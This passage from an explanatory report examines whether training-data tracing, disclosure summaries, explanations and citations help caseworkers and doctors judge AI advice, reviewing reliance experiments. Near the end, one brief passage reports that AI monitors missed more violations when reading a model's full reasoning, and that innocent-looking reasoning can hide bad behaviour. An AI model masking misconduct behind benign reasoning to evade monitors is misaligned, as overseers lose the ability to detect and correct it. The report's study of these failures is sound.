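2. Keep those that are long and contain uncommon words, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. Fetch up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. Merge overlapping stretches, then rank the documents by how closely their vocabulary matches the question and answer.

The training data for one model contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The search takes about 4.5 seconds because the index sorts every position in the data alphabetically by the text that follows it. The software can therefore find a phrase almost directly, as a reader finds a word in a dictionary.

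A match proves that the model's training data contained those words, and it often leads to the original web page. If the caseworker's assistant ran on OLMo, a match for "usually improve within two years" might lead to an insurer's leaflet about whiplash, which would give the caseworker a good reason to ignore the claim.

It doesn't prove that the leaflet caused the answer. Liu and colleagues say that users should not treat the documents as causes of an answer or as evidence for it. An experiment in *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) supports this caution by showing that a model can produce a passage word for word without having seen an exact copy. The researchers took 1,000 passages that a model had memorised, removed every exact copy from the training data and trained a new model, which could still complete a significant share of them exactly.

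A failed search is even weaker evidence about where an answer came from. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on program code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupted the match, and for longer passages the true source no longer ranked first. Paraphrasing a medical finding would probably cause the same problem.

The conclusion of an answer may be the hardest part to trace. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on a model's moral judgements and found little overlap with the training data, most of it in the surrounding reasoning rather than in the judgements. A search on the benefits assistant's answer might likewise find texts about chronic pain and working hours but nothing that explains the conclusion, "refuse".

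### What developers know and disclose

Outsiders can't run either method on most commercial models, because they don't have the data. The developers could, but their records may be poor. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) audited 1,858 datasets in 44 collections that developers use to teach models to follow instructions. Legal and AI experts traced each dataset's licence, its original sources and the datasets it derived from. They found that popular hosting sites gave no licence for more than 70% of the datasets and often listed the wrong licence for others. Curated collections like these should be easier to document than pages gathered from the open web.

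*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. The average score was about 41, down from 58 a year earlier, although more than half the questions were new and some of the old ones had become stricter. Companies earned 31% of the available points for disclosing how they acquired their data and 15% for disclosing its basic properties, such as size, languages and subject areas. Eight of the 13, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, scored zero on those properties.

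IBM earned every point on both topics, so disclosure is possible for a commercial developer. None of the 13 developers adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to advertise its model. An agency needs to know this because a model trained on the test questions will look more reliable than it is.

### Public summaries in Europe and California

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The duty began in August 2025, and the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. For models that were already on the market when the duty began, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

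Under the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), developers must name large public datasets, describe their other sources and summarise the most important websites they collected data from. They report the amount of text by ticking one of three broad bands. They don't have to list individual works or reveal the mix of sources, and the main requirements don't cover documents that a model retrieves while answering. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

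OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is seven pages long. A caseworker whose assistant ran on that model would learn the following:

| Topic | OpenAI's entry | Use to the caseworker |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | More than 10 trillion tokens | None |
| Large public datasets | Common Crawl, an archive of web pages | Very little, since it covers so much of the web |
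| Websites collected | Categories such as research repositories, government resources and community sites | Very little, since a medical claim could come from any of them |
| Dates | Web pages from about March 2013 to May 2026, and some data up to 6 August 2026 | A reason to check anything that changed recently |
| Languages | Many, with strong English coverage | A reason for more care with documents in other languages |
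| AI-generated data | Yes, including text from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 | A warning that a claim may come from an earlier model |

The last entry also makes tracing harder. Even a perfect method might trace the two-year claim to a paragraph that GPT-5.5 wrote, and the search for a source would have to start again from there. The summary omits which patient groups the medical material covers and where the data is known to be sparse.

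Other large developers have published similar documents. Researchers at Trinity College Dublin grade the summaries against 242 criteria, described in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). The latest count in the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* is 80 summaries found and 46 apparently missing. Most summaries from the largest companies get a C or C+ for transparency and between D+ and C for usefulness. In August the lab complained in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that most developers who used Common Crawl didn't give the version, and that none had named the specific websites they collected from.

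These grades measure how well a summary follows the template and serves people such as copyright holders, so they are of limited use to a caseworker. Bielik, a Polish model, got only a C+ for usefulness, with its lowest mark in the section on data collected from websites. But its developers used an optional field to explain that the data centred on Polish and EU law and administration. A Polish benefits office would find that explanation more useful than most of the entries in the table above, and a British office would know from it to consider a different model.

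California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to post a high-level summary of the training data for generative AI systems released since January 2022, covering 12 categories of information, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026). The summary must state the data's sources, when the developer collected it, and whether it includes copyrighted or personal material (Tech Newsday, *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law*, 2026). It would not identify the origin of a particular claim.

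Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block California's training data law, AB 2013, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", Bloomberg Law reported in *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, partly because xAI had relied on generalisations and hypothetical examples. The law firm Jones Walker notes that the judge didn't decide whether the law is constitutional. xAI appealed, and the campaign group CAIDP said on its page *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* that it expected a ruling later in 2026.

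### How much detail to demand

Developers have four main objections to disclosing more, and all of them are stronger against tracing individual answers than against a general record of the data.

Cost is a serious obstacle to calculating influence scores for every recommendation. But a developer writes a summary only once for each model. Some of the best grades in Dublin went to small organisations, such as the French company Pleias and the public Swiss AI Initiative, so the largest companies can hardly claim that they can't afford to write a good one.

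Privacy is a good reason not to let everyone search the training data. The data may contain the applicant's own posts on a chronic pain forum, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a tool like theirs makes personal and copyrighted material easier to find. But disclosing that the data includes patient forums does not expose any individual.

The copyright objection to disclosing training data is mainly about lawsuits. Wan and colleagues think that current cases discourage disclosure, and Anthropic settled one for $1.5 billion. The risk of being sued doesn't justify withholding the information, since one purpose of the European summary is to help copyright holders enforce their rights. A caseworker would need only the dates and subjects of the medical texts, not a list of books, and disclosing those would give a copyright holder little to sue over.

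The most reasonable objection to publishing the exact mix of sources is that it is a trade secret competitors could copy. Publishing the dates of the data and the patient groups it covers would reveal much less. A list of known gaps would show competitors where a model is weak, but an agency needs that information before using the model on disability claims.

Coarse records can therefore provide much of the information that decision support needs. Suppose a developer disclosed that the medical texts in its training data mostly predate 2024, concern hospital patients and contain little about fluctuating conditions. The agency could then reject any unsourced claim about such conditions, and would know which closed files to test first. The source attributes that American regulators are removing gave hospitals this kind of information about predictive tools. For a model trained on much of the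 web, the developer would have to sample and classify the medical texts to produce it, which takes some effort but doesn't require tracing individual answers.

Most published summaries contain less than this. A record of a model's training data also can't show what the model learned, so the agency would still have to test the assistant on its own cases.

The agency can require the assistant to find a document for every medical claim, and tell caseworkers to disregard any claim without one. For the two-year claim, this is easier than tracing it to training data. The model may not have learned the claim from that document, but the applicant can read it and object if it concerns patients with a different condition.

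## Experiments with people who read the explanations

Requiring a document for every medical claim protects the applicant only if someone opens the document and notices when it doesn't support the advice. Similarly, a true explanation helps only if the reader can use it. Researchers have therefore given explanations and sources to people, mostly doctors and paid online participants, and measured whether their decisions improved.

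### Accepting good advice and rejecting bad

Many studies ask people how much they trust a system, but more trust is an improvement only when the advice is right. It is more useful to look at what people do with the advice. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, use two rates from earlier work by Schemmer and colleagues. Each person answers alone, then sees the AI's answer and may change their own. The rates are:

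- of the cases where the person was wrong and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer;
- of the cases where the person was right and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person kept their own answer.

Ideally both would be 100%. Someone who always follows the AI scores 100% on accepting good advice and 0% on rejecting bad advice.

Some studies don't collect a first answer. They compare how often people agree with right advice and with wrong advice, which is cruder but still far better than counting agreement overall. Suppose caseworkers decide 100 claims, and the assistant's recommendation is right for 80 of them and wrong for 20:

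| | Recommendation only | Recommendation and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with right advice | 64 of 80 | 70 of 80 |
| Agreed with wrong advice | 8 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Agreed overall | 72 | 84 |
| Decided correctly | 64 + 12 = 76 | 70 + 6 = 76 |

The explanation led caseworkers to accept six more right recommendations and six more wrong ones, so they agreed with the recommendation on 12 more claims but their accuracy did not change.

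*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues against using outcomes to judge whether people were right to rely on an AI. Suppose a lender follows the same advice on two identical loan applications, and only one borrower repays. Judged by outcome, the lender was right to follow the advice in one case and wrong in the other, although nobody could have told the cases apart. The paper proposes asking instead whether the person followed the AI when it was likely to do better than they would. This is fairer to a caseworker, who can answer only for what they could have known, but it is harder to measure, and most experiments still grade by outcome.

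### A heat map that revealed the fault

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a biased model. The researchers recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each read descriptions of patients with respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Some cases came with predictions from a reasonably accurate model, and others with predictions from a deliberately biased one. Half the clinicians also saw heat maps showing which parts of the X-ray the model had used.

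Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how far this changed, in percentage points:

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered about two of the eleven points lost to the biased model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The margin of error runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so a modest benefit is still possible.

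These heat maps exposed the fault. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe a biased model that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heat map highlighted low bone density, which has nothing to do with pneumonia. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had considered the explanations obvious and expected clinicians to notice. So an explanation can point to the real cause of an output without its reader noticing the problem. The result fits the objection by Ghassemi and colleagues that doctors can't use heat maps to judge a single output. A plain sentence saying that the model had relied on the patient's age might have worked better, but the study didn't test one.

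Heat maps don't seem to add much to good advice either. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. The AI's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heat maps brought it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.

### When people and the AI are equally good

Some early studies found that explanations made people more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that the AI in those studies was much more accurate than the people, so anything that made people follow it would have helped. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, people with the AI 75%, and the AI alone 87%, so using the AI without people would have given the most accurate results.

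Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. About 100 people did each version of each task. On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence scored 89%, better than either alone. People who also saw the words behind the AI's answer highlighted scored 88%.

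The results behind that unchanged average followed the pattern in the invented table. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For the logic questions, a researcher had written an argument for every option, including the wrong ones, much as a language model can.

The book reviews were an exception. Explanations improved accuracy on them by about 5% when the AI was wrong, possibly because most people found its mistakes easy to spot. A caseworker might similarly notice when an assistant misreads a date, but not when it gives the employer slightly too much weight.

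In this study, the confidence figures helped as much as the explanations, but the researchers had first adjusted the figures to match how often the AI was right. An assistant's confidence figure of "85%" may not have been adjusted this way.

### Explanations and sources in chatbot answers

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, separated the effect of explanations from the effect of sources. They gave 308 people eight factual questions each, with answers from an invented AI called Theta. Half the answers were wrong, but participants didn't know the proportion. Some answers came with a paragraph of explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither.

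| Added to the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column averages accuracy on right and wrong answers. People agreed with bare wrong answers more often than with bare right ones because the researchers picked questions that most people get wrong.

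Explanations made people more likely to agree with an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Sources alone helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but adding an explanation removed much of this protection against wrong answers. Explanations also made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions. When a wrong answer appeared alone, 65.3% of participants wanted to ask one, compared with 27.6% when it came with an explanation. In a benefits office, for example, staff who see an explanation might not ask whether the file contains anything else.

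People agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, and with 83.3% when it was consistent. In one contradictory case, Theta wrongly answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would put only about half of them there. Only three questions had such contradictions, so differences between the questions may account for some of the gap. But if the effect is real, training a model to write more consistent explanations could remove a useful warning sign without removing the errors.

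### How often people open the sources

Of Kim's 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, and 45 opened at least one every time they had the chance. Overall, participants opened a link in about 26% of the answers that had them.

Opening a source seemed to help, but most people who did so still answered incorrectly when Theta was wrong. They gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but ignored them. Participants chose whether to click, so part of this difference may be because more careful people were more likely to do so.

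Adding links to a wrong answer that came with nothing else also raised participants' confidence, from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale. The links in this experiment were real and relevant, but the audits of AI search found many that didn't support the claims beside them. People who are reassured by a link without opening it would be equally reassured by one that doesn't support the claim.

Caseworkers may open citations more often than paid online participants because more depends on the answer, or less often because they have other claims to process. The agency can find out by logging which citations they open. The FDA's exemption for software that lets doctors independently review the basis of a recommendation also depends on doctors reviewing it.

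### Doctors who had to check every citation

Chanda and colleagues avoided the problem of unopened sources by requiring doctors to judge every one. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw an answer from CORA, a retrieval system running on the open-weight model Llama-4 Scout, and the passages it cited. They had to rate whether each passage supported CORA's answer before they could change their own.

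Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Overall, they accepted good advice 64.3% of the time and rejected bad advice 64.6% of the time, but both rates depended heavily on what they thought of the citations:

| Doctor's view of the citations | Accepted good advice | Rejected bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
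| None supports the answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When a wrong answer seemed to have a supporting citation, doctors gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues point out that a passage can be about the right disease or drug without containing the evidence needed to settle the question, and that the doctors did not reliably notice when that evidence was missing. The benefits agency's guideline could mislead a caseworker in the same way. It is the right document and contains the right threshold, but it doesn't include the number of days the applicant was unable to stand.

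The figures for bad advice come from only 48 decisions, and the researchers didn't assign good and bad citations at random. A doctor who found CORA's wrong answer convincing may have rated the cited passage generously and switched to that answer, in which case the citation didn't cause the switch. No group saw answers without citations, so the study couldn't measure how much the citations added to the gain in accuracy.

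### Step-by-step explanations in radiology

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable recent result. The researchers randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Each radiologist assessed 20 cases. Those given step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those given a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

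Some of the gain may come from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning, compared with 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. The gain remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference. It was no longer significant when the researchers looked only at cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, but this analysis excluded cases where advice could have made a large difference.

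Doctors who saw step-by-step reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about 30% of the time, about as often as doctors who saw a diagnosis alone. Doctors who saw the list of five diagnoses followed GPT-4's top choice in most of the cases where it was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list makes doctors feel they have considered everything.

When GPT-4's diagnosis was right, doctors who saw step-by-step reasoning followed the diagnosis about as often when the reasoning contained errors (94.0%) as when it was correct (90.8%). This doesn't harm the diagnosis, but a caseworker who behaved the same way could reach the right decision and then send the applicant a false reason for it.

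*AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which a language model's explanations made doctors more likely to agree with its diagnoses, even though the explanations contained a fair number of errors.

### Can readers follow a reasoning text?

Some agencies may show caseworkers the model's raw reasoning as well as its finished explanation. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people reading such reasoning can tell which earlier sentence a later one depended on. The reasoning came from two open-weight models, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-32B, working on school maths problems. To find the true dependencies, they deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model rewrite the later sentence. If the later sentence's meaning changed, they counted it as dependent on the deleted one.

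In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The model's reasoning includes the line "Each sprint is 60 meters," and readers had to choose which of four earlier lines it depended on. The correct answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because deleting that line changed what the model wrote next. Another option, which restated the problem and included the 60 metres, looks like the more natural choice, but deleting it changed nothing, presumably because the model could still read the figure in the question.

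Eighty graduates answered 50 such questions and got 29% right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Nobody scored 50% or higher. Education, experience with AI and time spent on a question made no significant difference to accuracy. The most popular answer was right for only 40% of the questions. Participants got 38% right on DeepSeek's texts and 21% on Qwen's, which is below chance.

This is good evidence that a sentence's apparent role in a reasoning text is a poor guide to its effect on the next sentence. It is weaker evidence about decisions, because the test measured changes to the next sentence rather than to the final answer. In the James example, the deleted line affected only the order in which the model did things. A caseworker mostly wants to know which document mattered, and readers in the study weren't asked that.

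In the British government's test with GPT-6.2 Astra, an AI reviewer also missed more violations when it read the full reasoning. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue.

### Explanations that people can check

Fok and Weld argue that explanations help when they let a person check the AI's answer. Suppose an AI says that there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, a person has to trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI draws the path, the person can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. People can then catch the AI's mistakes even if the AI is less accurate than they are. Most explanations don't allow this kind of check. For example, highlighting the words that led an AI to call a review positive doesn't show that the review is positive.

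Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people check the AI's answer. In all five where it did, people and the AI together did better than either alone. There was no such clear gain in the other 24, which included predictions about loans, pretrial detention and reoffending. Fok and Weld knew the results when they did the sorting, which may have influenced how they classified borderline cases.

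They conclude that, for a single decision, it matters more that an explanation can be checked than that it is faithful. This is a serious challenge to anyone who wants faithful explanations mainly to improve decisions. If the assistant wrote "page three of the medical report gives four bad days in seven, and the guideline requires more than half", the caseworker could confirm both points in a minute, whatever had led the assistant to write it.

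But the caseworker can only partly check the paragraph about full shifts. They can confirm that the employer's letter mentions full shifts, but not that the letter should outweigh the doctor's report. Fok and Weld discuss a similar difficulty with finding the nearest of a maze's three exits. They predict that people would need to see the shortest path to each exit, not just a path to one. By the same logic, the assistant should set out the best evidence for an award next to the best evidence for refusal.

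Showing people the case for more than one answer is a sensible proposal, but the evidence so far is mixed. Bansal and colleagues highlighted the words supporting each of two possible answers, which did not significantly improve accuracy. Radiologists who saw five diagnoses were worse at rejecting bad advice than those who saw one.

An agency could also make caseworkers stop and think, for example by having them commit to a view before they see the advice. According to Fok and Weld, such methods make people more accurate, but the work is slower, takes more effort and is less satisfying. The doctors in Chanda's study had to answer first and then rate every citation. They still accepted a good deal of bad advice, though they might have accepted more without the ratings.

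Researchers also disagree about when people should see an AI's explanation or advice. Fok and Weld warn that people who see an explanation before forming a view tend to stick to the explanation. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions helped doctors more when they came early. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI advice improved doctors' diagnoses whether it came before or after their own opinion. The doctors did not clearly do better than the AI alone in either case.

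Recording the caseworker's view first also lets a benefits agency calculate both reliance rates from its own appeals and spot checks. An appeal panel could see whether the assistant had changed the caseworker's mind.

### What short experiments leave out

Bansal's participants spent about 17 seconds on each review, and Kim's spent about a minute on each question. None of them had to defend an answer to an appeal panel a year later, so these experiments can't show how that prospect would affect a caseworker. It might make the caseworker check the medical report more carefully, but it might also make them follow the assistant more often, since "the system recommended it" is a convenient defence.

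Errors were also common. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and about a fifth to a third of GPT-4's advice was wrong, depending on the format. A caseworker whose assistant is wrong once in 50 claims may stop looking for mistakes, and a session of 20 or 50 questions is too short to show this.

The experiments also measured whether the reader made the right decision at the time, but an explanation can be useful later. If the assistant had written that it recommended refusal because of the earlier decision, an auditor reading 500 files might have noticed the same sentence in 90 of them, even if the caseworker had missed its significance. Fok and Weld limit their argument to single decisions and accept that explanations may be more useful for debugging, audits and legal compliance.

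None of these studies gave the explanation to the person the decision was about. An applicant knows things the caseworker doesn't, such as whether the employer provided a chair, and may catch an error that would look reasonable to a doctor or an online participant.

In a better, longer experiment, researchers could plant a misleading earlier refusal in a set of fictional files and have caseworkers decide them with the assistant's help. Some caseworkers would get the assistant's usual explanation, while others would be told which documents had changed the recommendation, based on rerunning the file. Months later, people playing the applicants and the appeal panel would receive the records and try to work out what had gone wrong. The researchers would count how many of them found the earlier refusal.
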